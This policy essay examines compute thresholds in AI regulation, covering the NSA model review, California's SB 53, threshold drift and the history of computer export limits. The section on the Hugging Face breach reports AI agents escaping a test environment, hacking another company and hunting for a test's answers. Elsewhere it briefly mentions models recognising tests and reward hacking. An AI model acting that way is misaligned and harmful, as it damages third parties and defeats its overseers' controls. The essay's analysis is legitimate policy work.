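Read literally, that sentence puts the director in charge of setting the threshold. Many commentators think it also covers the decision on each model. Tech Policy Press, for example, reported that the director would make the final decision on whether a given model crosses the threshold. A separate provision allows developers to ask "the Federal Government" whether a model they are building qualifies. Under either reading, the director controls which models the order covers.

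A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and helps to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order bars the use of this part to create a mandatory licence for new models. The direct burden is therefore small if the threshold covers a harmless model, as with the light duties that Heim and Koessler would attach to a compute threshold. At METR's figure of one or two weeks per evaluation, 30 days would allow two to four evaluations in sequence.

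The label itself is not voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected in Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA uses a benchmark "you can't see or contest", but he acknowledged that a company can decline to hand over its model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, doubts that companies feel free to refuse. She points out that while officials were preparing the framework, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days.

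Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the result. According to Fortune (2026), neither the public nor much of the industry knows what the thresholds are, which models they cover or which partners get early access.

Supporters have a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. An adversary who knew the tests could work out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also makes it hard for a developer to retrain a model until it scores just below the limit. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the main purpose is to give the government a head start in understanding new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes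 that early access may help agencies find vulnerabilities and possible abuses sooner.

These are better reasons for keeping the test secret than for keeping the threshold secret. De Mooy accepts that the government can reasonably review powerful models before release. But she notes that export-control rules have long published their thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The NSA could similarly publish a description of the cyber abilities that trigger a review. Developers would need to be able to apply that description without seeing the test, and its wording might be as open to interpretation as "substantial help".

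Inside the NSA, the threshold may work as a precise rule, since officials can settle it before they test a model. A developer that does not know the threshold is much like a driver in Montana who could not find out what speed was reasonable. The developer is somewhat better off because it can ask the government before releasing the model, and the order directs officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Tech Policy Press raises the possibility that developers without security clearance may not learn how their own models scored.

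Opinion is also divided on who should decide. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Where experts are scarce, this arrangement has the advantage of giving the judgment to an organisation that already employs specialists in cyber operations and has intelligence about attackers that Koessler and colleagues think companies lack.

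The NSA's experts will still have to test models that turn out not to qualify. If the agency examines 30 models a year and finds three above the line, it has to run 30 evaluations to identify those three. A compute threshold, by contrast, reduces the number of models before anyone tests them. The NSA may be using an informal filter, since Semafor cites a Politico report that the vetting will cover only the top products of American developers. In late August, however, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a much wider ambition, although the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. Wider access would leave the experts with more models to test, so the NSA's threshold would save less of their time.

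Some models may never be tested. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. A mandatory compute threshold would at least require a reluctant developer to identify itself.

Nobody outside the government can tell whether the NSA is applying its threshold well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the same director set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for funding. Their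 assessments would add time and cost but would allow the kind of comparison that the Braithwaites made in nursing homes.

The order requires the agencies to maintain the benchmark as well as develop it. If cyber tests reach their ceiling as quickly as METR's software tasks did, the government will need people to write harder ones every few months. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how much money and staff the benchmarking would have and which organisations would do the technical work.

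## How fast training compute drifts from the risk it stands for

A compute threshold cannot reach a ceiling as METR's tasks did, because a developer can always count a larger number of operations. It goes out of date when the link between operations and ability changes. A fixed threshold becomes under-inclusive as developers find ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a model that could help someone make a weapon may one day need fewer than 10^26 of them. It can also become over-inclusive, because chips get cheaper and companies spend more on them, so models that nobody considers exceptional pass 10^26.

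### Two corrections, 144 times apart

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold at 10^26 operations because the largest models at the time use about that much compute and seem dangerous. Suppose also that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, while the largest training runs grow fourfold. Both rates are within the range of published estimates.

Two years later, a developer can get the ability that worried the legislature with a ninth of the compute, about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and the largest training runs use 1.6 × 10^27. Legislators should lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10^25 if they want to cover every model as able as the ones they first had in mind, or raise it to 1.6 × 10^27, 144 times higher, if they want to cover only the leading models. A threshold left at 10^26 would miss some models with the ability that worried them and cover others that are no longer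 among the leaders.

The size of the first correction also depends on society's defences. If software companies fix the flaws that a model could exploit, the same ability does less harm, so a legislature that wants to keep danger at a fixed level need not lower its compute threshold by the full amount.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and damage, not by how a model compares with others. But its yearly review is meant to keep the definition of a frontier model applying to models at the frontier. If training runs kept growing, the Department of Technology could follow that goal and recommend a higher compute threshold, even while models below the old threshold were becoming capable of the harm the Act describes.

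Experts also disagree about whether to raise or lower the thresholds. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU's threshold is fixed while the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. He reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising it from 10^25 to 10^26, with periodic reviews. Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. Both recommendations could be right if the higher threshold is meant to single out the leading models and the lower one to catch a fixed level of ability.

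### How long a fixed number lasts

The life of a threshold aimed at a fixed level of danger depends on two quantities. One is the margin m, the compute that the first dangerous model needs divided by the threshold. The other is g, the factor by which the compute needed for that ability falls each year. The threshold then lasts

t = ln m ÷ ln g

years before a dangerous model can slip below it. If danger begins at 10^27 operations and the threshold is 10^26, the margin is ten.

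Estimates of g vary widely. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a range of roughly 2 to 6, drawn from earlier research. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, gives 3 to 60. The table uses the ends of both ranges and 16, a value in between. The third column shows how many operations an ability that needed 10^26 when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would need by 1 January 2027, the deadline for the first review. The last column shows how many cases a year the invented rule, which takes 18 cases to make up for the work of drafting it, would need if it lasts only as long as a tenfold margin.

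| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed by January 2027 | Cases a year to repay drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 4.2 × 10^25 | 5 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 2.5 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 14 |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 3.1 × 10^24 | 22 |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 6.0 × 10^23 | 32 |

A legislature that sets its threshold exactly where danger begins has no margin. Because the formula uses logarithms, a hundredfold margin lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one, though it may cover many more harmless models.

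The drift also depends on how quickly officials respond. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust the Act's definitions by regulation. According to the analysis for the California Assembly, amendments meant to answer opponents' concerns removed that power, along with the bill's coverage of models below the compute threshold. The Department of Technology can now only recommend a new threshold, which the legislature must pass. If lawmakers took a year after the first deadline, the threshold would be 27 months old, and at the threefold rate the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen almost twelvefold. The EU's AI Act provides for updates to its threshold but, as Ansari notes, has no formula for adjusting it automatically, so someone has to justify each new figure.

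Missing a dangerous model matters much more under a stricter law. Barnett considers an international ban on training above a fixed amount of compute. The ban would work only if dangerous models need large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and if models below the threshold stay harmless. As algorithms improve, governments would have to lower the threshold and monitor smaller and smaller clusters. In Barnett's worst case, a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

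By the European Commission's figures, one H100 chip at 50 percent utilisation performs about 1.6 × 10^22 operations a year. An ability that now takes 10^26 operations to train would have to need about 6,400 times less compute before one chip could train it in a year. That would take eight years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, five if it fell sixfold and a little over two if it fell sixtyfold, setting aside whether the model would fit in one chip's memory. Nobody knows whether any of these rates would hold for so long. Barnett expects that a ban meant to last more than a few months would probably also have to restrict AI research itself.

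### Why the estimates differ

To estimate g, a researcher can choose a level of performance and compare the first model that reached it with a later model that reached it with less compute. If the compute fell from 8 × 10^24 operations to 10^24 in 18 months, g is 4. The estimate depends on how the researcher measures performance and which operations they count.

Two measures of a model's performance are its pre-training loss, which is how badly it predicts text before any later training, and its scores on tests of what it can do once finished. The two can diverge because companies use reinforcement learning after pre-training to teach models to write code or solve scientific problems. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published on 4 December 2026. He compared the pre-training loss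 of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the capability score rose by 22 points. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. An estimate of algorithmic progress based on loss would miss these gains. An estimate based on test scores would include them, but it might also include some gains that are less real, since a developer can train a model on tasks that resemble the tests.

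Which operations a researcher counts can change an estimate even more. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and a year later uses it to train a smaller model of equal ability with 10^24. A researcher who counts only the second run will find a fiftyfold improvement in a year, while one who counts both runs will find none.

A legislator therefore needs an estimate that counts operations as the statute does. The California act counts reinforcement learning, so a developer that uses a lot of it to make a model more capable will also raise the model's official total. The legislator also needs an estimate for the specific ability the law is about, because a figure for language models in general could be far too high or too low for a model's ability to help someone make a nerve agent.

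### What a short life costs

In the invented example, an agency with six cases a year that redrafted its whole rule each time would recover the drafting time only at the slowest rate in the table. But it could keep the text and revise only the number. Suppose that a revision takes 90 expert-days and is needed whenever the compute required for the dangerous ability has dropped tenfold. If that compute falls threefold a year, revisions take 43 of the 180 days the rule saves annually, and the agency recovers its drafting time in about four years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, revisions take 160 days annually, and recovery takes 27 years.

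These figures suit a rule that settles what a few large developers must do. A trigger applies to many more cases and would easily reach even 32 a year, so its drafting costs are a small problem compared with its mistakes.

Suppose that 200 developers a year check a compute threshold and that each saves 30 expert-days compared with applying a vague standard. At $1,000 per expert-day, the total saving is $6 million a year. A single incident causing $1 billion in damage, the level that SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe, would cancel about 167 years of those savings. The threshold would still be worth having if the models it missed added less than about 0.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of such an incident. Nobody can measure a probability that small for AI, but when the potential harm is this large, even a small added risk from missed models would outweigh the savings.

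### Ordinary models above the line

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold each year, so a leading developer's runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half. Cheaper chips explain only part of this, because the computing a dollar buys grows only about 1.4-fold a year, according to an estimate Heim and Koessler cite. The rest has to come from companies spending roughly three times as much each year.

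A firm with a fixed budget increases its training compute much more slowly. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $7 million paid for about 10^25 operations. If the firm spent $7 million on every later run, it would need seven years to reach 10^26 through cheaper chips alone. But algorithms would improve too, and if they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the firm's $7 million run would match the ability of a 2024 run of 10^26 operations after about 19 months. For more than five years after that, the firm could stay under a 10^26 threshold while training models as able as those the threshold first covered. So at ordinary firms, a threshold aimed at a fixed level of danger would err mostly by missing models that reach that level.

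The projections in the law-firm alert on Mondaq, about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, imply that the number of covered models will nearly double every year. Whether that makes the law over-inclusive depends on its purpose. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025, so a law aimed at a fixed level of danger should cover it. If the law is aimed at the frontier, though, it would cover many models that are far behind.

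An agency will more easily notice ordinary models that pass the threshold than dangerous models that fall below it. Developers of the ordinary models file reports, which adds to the agency's work, and companies complain, but nobody sends the agency anything about the dangerous models. An agency that adjusts the threshold in response to the reports and complaints it receives will tend to raise it.

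### Compute that the thresholds leave out

A model also uses compute each time it answers a question, a process called inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU threshold, the rescinded American order and Britain's voluntary approach, and finds that none attaches any obligation to inference compute. This omission matters because inference compute often changes what a model can do.

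The simplest way to get more from a trained model is to let it try many times. If a model solves a problem on 5 percent of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent, and the training compute stays the same. A model can also reason at length before it answers. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe an early case in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, whose network played much worse alone than when combined with a search through possible moves.

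Repeated attempts help only if the user can tell which one worked. Someone trying to break into a computer usually can, but someone with fifty suggested methods for growing a pathogen might have to test each in a laboratory. Compute used to run a model should therefore weaken a training threshold more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, though this is deduced from how the method works and has not been measured.

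Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model answering in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute to answer, but he does not measure this. The user has to pay for the extra compute on every task, which may put such abilities out of reach of a poor attacker. Barnett notes that if dangerous amounts of inference need a large cluster, governments that monitor large clusters would still see it. However, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

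Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also report that inference accounted for 60 percent of Google's machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021. That figure covers all of Google's users, so it is little help in estimating how much one person would need to spend on one attack.

Ansari, citing Pistillo and Villalobos, lists three other ways around a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components from other models, or expand a model it already has. How well these work depends largely on how a statute counts compute. California's counts the original run along with the fine-tuning, which partly closes the first gap.

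Before a model can be distilled, somebody has to train its parent. If the parent needed more than 10^26 operations, the threshold will have covered it, and officials will have had a chance to learn about its abilities before smaller copies appear. With a better algorithm, officials may not get that chance, because the first dangerous model can itself be below the threshold. An agency that finds a dangerous ability in a covered model should therefore expect the same ability in models below the threshold soon afterwards, through distillation or because other developers have caught up.

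### Anthropic's claim about its own models

According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less computation to train than California's threshold of 10^26 operations, some of them far less. The models below the threshold included some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, he said, and he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

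If that is right, it contradicts the trend people usually extrapolate. By July 2024, independent researchers estimated that several models had passed 10^25 operations. Fourfold annual growth for two years would put their successors above 1.6 × 10^26, and most of Anthropic's models would be well above California's threshold. Projections of 30 or 200 covered models would also be too high if other leading developers had become as efficient.

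There are good reasons to be cautious about the claim. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified it, and in IT之家's account McCandlish gave no figure for any particular model. The total also depends on what Anthropic counts. A model distilled from a larger parent could take less than 10^26 operations to train even if Anthropic had used far more to train the parent. The claim also makes Anthropic look efficient and supports its campaign to change the threshold.

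On the other hand, a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to draw attention to models the law doesn't cover. McCandlish said a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He also acknowledged that publishing the information would have a downside for the company, since laboratories normally keep training compute secret from competitors.

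A threshold for the frontier conflicts with one for a fixed level of danger because the largest training runs keep growing. But if some frontier models need less than 10^26 operations, California's Department of Technology would have to recommend a lower number even to keep the definition covering frontier models.

Anthropic said "most", not "all", so one large model could still make it a frontier developer under SB 53. But some duties apply to each model separately. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model. It would not have to publish one for a more capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

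McCandlish expects faster progress as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms. That would raise g while a threshold was in force. If the compute needed for an ability fell threefold in one year and sixfold in the next, it would fall 18-fold in total, but a legislature that had assumed a steady threefold rate would have planned for a ninefold fall.

He made his disclosure 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, which did not require it. Relying on such a disclosure is awkward for a trigger that is supposed to save expertise, because the agency would have learned from one of the companies it regulates that its proxy was failing.

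### The Hugging Face breach

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had kept an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, outside regulation. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. They believe the agent was looking for the answers to its test instead of solving it.

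The public evidence does not show whether the threshold was the reason. OpenAI said several models took part, primarily an internal research model with reduced safeguards. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the company has not identified all of them and has described them only as a combination of GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the main model's training passed 10^26 operations. McCandlish cannot easily tell either, since he acknowledged that Anthropic does not have other developers' training data.

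The Act might have missed the breach even if every model involved had been trained with 10^27 operations. According to National Law Review's summary, a developer must report unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, a loss of control over a model that results in death or bodily injury, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. A break-in at another company that hurt nobody would qualify only if the model had used such deception, which would take an investigation to establish. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also describes the Act's bar for reportable incidents as high. The breach is thus better evidence that the drafters defined incidents too narrowly than that compute had drifted from the risk.

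California's official response has so far concentrated on incidents and oversight. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's main proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days.

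Neither list of proposals includes a new figure for training compute. Standards that apply to all AI companies would make the 10^26 threshold less important, since a company could not escape them by staying below it. But someone would then have to decide which of many companies deserve the experts' time, which is the problem the threshold was meant to solve. One proposal would help officials notice drift earlier by requiring developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. These disclosures could warn the state that algorithms were about to improve faster.

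The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November without waiting for new legislation, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on how much compute it took to train a model. OpenAI's liability may depend on whether its safeguards were adequate, much as Stanko's depended on whether his speed was reasonable, and the parties will probably need experts to argue about that long after the event. The court has not yet tested the allegations.

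### Whether a drifting filter is still worth having

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has made one of the best-known cases against compute thresholds. In Ansari's summary, she argues that they are shortsighted because they ignore what happens when people use a model, that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute sometimes means less risk.

Hooker complains that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not reliably mean more risk. Officials can fix the first problem by changing the threshold, provided they notice in time. They cannot fix the second this way, because no number will separate the dangerous models from the harmless ones. Black and her colleagues saw the same difficulty with the size of customers' orders.

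Kaplan's figures support part of the second complaint. GPT-4.5 had a lower pre-training loss than o3 but also a lower capability score. A lower loss usually means that the developer used more compute on pre-training. Kaplan cited the comparison to oppose a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the industry adopt pre-training loss as a common speed limit. That limit would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

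IT之家 also reports that Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour falls as its models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. For that part of the risk, the larger models look safer. Kaplan warned that the comparison is less clear than it seems because the models are also getting better at recognising tests. A larger model that misbehaves less often could also do more damage when it does misbehave.

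Compute can rank close rivals wrongly and still separate them from the thousands of models that pose no comparable danger. GPT-4.5 and o3 are both leading models from one company, while the small models that the European Commission used to choose its 10^23 threshold took hundreds of times less compute than a 10^25 run. Heim and Koessler would use compute only for this broad sorting, to decide which models to examine. Ansari similarly calls training thresholds a useful pre-screen, "necessary" but "not sufficient", and cites Pistillo and colleagues, who would add capability tests and monitoring after release.

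This defence works better against over-inclusion than against misses, because later tests can correct only over-inclusion. In the earlier example, ten of 100 models are dangerous, and the threshold catches six of them along with eight harmless ones. If each test takes 30 expert-days, testing only the covered models takes 420 days, compared with 3,000 for all 100, but four dangerous models go unexamined. If a looser threshold caught nine dangerous models and 31 harmless ones, testing those 40 would take 1,200 days, or 260 more days for each extra dangerous model found. That seems worthwhile if the law is meant to prevent catastrophes, but an agency with two testers might not have the time.

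Drift makes this trade-off worse every year unless someone moves the threshold, and a threshold that covers more models requires more testers. In June 2025, before the legislature passed SB 53, an expert report for California objected to fixed thresholds as both too narrow and too broad. According to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the report preferred to judge a model by its abilities, how widely people can use it, where they use it and how it behaves under hostile testing. On that approach, a small model that helps design malware would attract scrutiny, while a large one that only analyses business data might not. Those criteria should drift less than a count of operations, but each requires an expert to examine the model first, which is the work a filter is meant to avoid.

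The way a statute counts compute can also change how companies build models. Kaplan warned that a limit on pre-training alone could push developers towards reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can train a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training compute could have the same effect on a developer close to the threshold. California's broader count removes most of that incentive but makes the accounting harder. It also excludes the compute customers use after release, and to measure that, officials would have to ask the companies that run the models.

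## How fixed technical lines aged in export controls and other fields

Compute thresholds for AI are only about three years old, too young to show what officials do with them once they go out of date. The American limit on computer exports has a longer record. From the early 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell a computer above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. The government raised the limit repeatedly and in 2006 replaced the unit in which it measured speed. Congress's auditors examined most of these changes, so we can see who did the work and how well.

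### How long each computer limit lasted

Fast computers can help a country design nuclear weapons, break codes and build better aircraft, but they also help it forecast the weather. An official reading an export form cannot tell which use the buyer intends, so the United States used speed as a proxy for military risk. It measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which engineers calculated from a machine's design without running it. MTOPS is a rate, whereas a compute threshold for AI is a total number of operations.

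*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, traces the export limits on computer speed. The table gives the speed of the fastest computer that a civilian buyer in China or Russia could obtain without an individual licence.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Time until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | About 2 years |
| 1994 | 1,500 | About 2 years |
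| January 1996 | 7,000 | 3½ years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 1 year |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 4 years 3 months, until the new unit |

Over the ten years to 2002, the limit roughly doubled each year on average, and the procedure for changing it was sometimes too slow. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling fast computers to China, Russia and similar countries. At first, an increase in the notification level could not take effect until six months after the President justified it to Congress. President Clinton announced a level of 12,500 MTOPS in February 2000, which took effect on 14 August, and he announced its replacement 16 days later.

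### The work behind the numbers

The 1996 limits relied heavily on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. The researchers concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already so widespread that nobody could control them, and that the same would be true of 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no data or analysis to support these conclusions. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the researchers thought a model would become hard to track once companies had sold between 200 and several thousand units. Officials also could not explain why they had set a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers if nobody could control machines below 4,000.

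No one had worked out what the buyers could do with the machines, either. The Stanford team was supposed to study this but said the government did not collect the necessary information. The Defense Department made no threat assessment because nobody had asked it to.

The Energy Department finished a study of nuclear weapons in June 1998, two and a half years after the limits changed. It found that the benefit of a fast computer depended on how much data a country had from nuclear tests. India and Pakistan had just carried out tests and might now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. A country starting a nuclear programme could probably build only simple weapons, for which a personal computer was enough. The government had set different limits for four groups of countries, but it had put India, Pakistan, China and Russia in the same group.

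The higher limits reduced the government's work. The Commerce Department approved 395 export licences for these computers in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997, although GAO cautioned that other causes may have contributed. Much of the work moved to exporters, who had to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military. In China, they often lacked the information to decide, and sometimes only the American government had that information. After the change, 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million.

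Congress responded with the 1997 law, which gave officials ten days to object to each planned sale and required them to check on the machines after delivery. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was where it should be but not what it was doing, partly because they had no training in computers. By January 2002 they were about 700 inspections behind. Some machines on the inspection list were no longer fast enough to need a licence, so inspectors were still spending time enforcing an outdated line.

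The same law required the President to justify each increase by addressing whether other countries sold such machines, all their potential military uses and the effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the President's report on the increase to 28,000 MTOPS covered 22 of 172 known military uses. Staff at the Defense Department agency responsible for that part said they lacked the resources to do their own review, so they took three of the ten categories from an existing study. Of the 172 uses, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that civilian buyers could now obtain freely.

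Officials set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the next increase, to 85,000 MTOPS, was also inadequately justified.

The rise to 190,000 followed a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and the President's report named ten companies that would produce them. GAO contacted the ten companies for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making one and that some of the others had no plans to. The Commerce Department had looked at the companies' websites but had not formally studied what foreign firms could supply, because industry had already made its case informally.

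These audits show that the government justified the higher limits badly, but not that the limits did harm. When GAO asked agencies in 1998 whether countries of concern had illicitly upgraded American machines beyond the limits, the agencies had no evidence of it. The State Department argued in 2002 that control was no longer effective because a country could link ordinary computers into a cluster. But a Defense Department analysis had concluded the previous October that a cluster was not as capable as a single high-performance machine.

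Officials also had to choose between a limit based on military usefulness and one that followed the market, and more staff work would not have removed that choice. The designers of the F-22, America's most advanced fighter, had used a computer of 958 MTOPS, but by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000. A limit low enough to keep the F-22 designers' computing power out of foreign hands would have required licences for office equipment, while a limit that followed the market let machines with known military uses be exported without a licence. Officials followed the market, and much of their evidence came from companies that wanted a higher limit. Legislators who set a compute threshold for AI face the same choice between tying it to a fixed level of danger and moving it with the frontier.

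### Replacing the unit

Changing the threshold could not fix the flaws in its unit, MTOPS. The Stanford researchers had called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995, and by 2001 GAO and two expert panels wanted to abandon it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, explained the problems in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula counted simple operations that cheap processors could do quickly for sound and video, which could double a machine's apparent power for scientific work. It also underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and mattered more for national security.

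Using MTOPS also no longer saved expertise. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), calculating the figure for some computers required secret design details, and even with those details experts had difficulty agreeing on the result.

The replacement, weighted teraflops (WT), counts only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The guide's examples use processors that run at 2.6 billion cycles a second and complete two operations per cycle, so each one scores

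2.6 × 2 ÷ 1,000 × 0.3 = 0.00156 WT

A Cray supercomputer with 1,024 processors scores about 1.6 WT, more than twice the new limit of 0.75. But if a buyer links the same number of processors in groups of four over an ordinary office network, the formula counts only one group. The cluster scores 0.006 WT and needs no licence under that limit, however many groups the buyer adds.

Officials knew about this gap. They decided they could still control specialised machines but not clusters of ordinary ones, and some clusters in China already ranked among the world's fastest computers. A compute threshold for AI does not have this weakness, because it adds up the operations of every chip in a training run, however the developer connects them, but it does miss any operations that the law leaves out.

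The change took a lot of work. The Defense and Energy Departments ran an assessment in 2004, and a committee of industry and government specialists developed the formula. In April 2005 the United States proposed the limit to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, and the group agreed in December. The President then had to report to Congress, whose 1997 law referred to the old measure by name. The new unit took effect on 24 April 2006, more than ten years after the Stanford researchers' warning.

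The bureau expected applications for high-performance computers to fall by about 90 percent, or six fewer over the next six months. That would save few licence decisions for so much expert work. But sellers of ordinary machines can also tell from the trigger that they need no licence, and application counts leave out the applications this spares them.

Officials also had to find every place where the old unit appeared. One provision exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress about certain sales to countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. From 1998 the main control level was 2,000, so no controlled computer qualified for the exemption, but the bureau "repeatedly overlooked" it until 2006. Another provision still used a limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip. These numbers were all in one agency's regulations,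 whereas California, New York and Illinois have each written 10^26 into a separate statute, so correcting one will leave the other two unchanged.

The revisions continued under the new unit. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) reflects one rise in the limit, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) announced another, and the Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) brought a further one. In February 2023 the Bureau revised a licence exception based on the unit, to carry out decisions the Wassenaar countries had made 14 months earlier.

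### Chips designed to fall below the line

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department set technical limits on the AI training chips that companies could sell to China without a licence. A chip needed a licence if its processing performance reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule calculated processing performance by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 reached 4,992 and 600, so it needed a licence.

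Nvidia had to bring only one of the figures below its limit. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing performance but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified its faster H100 the same way to make the H800. Slower links matter most when thousands of chips work together, and engineers can partly compensate for them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

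The department revised the rule on 17 October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange figure, so that any chip reaching 4,800 needed a licence, and added limits on performance density (performance divided by chip area). Without the density limits, a company could have sold several small, powerful chips in place of one large one. A lower tier began at 2,400 for chips of moderate density.

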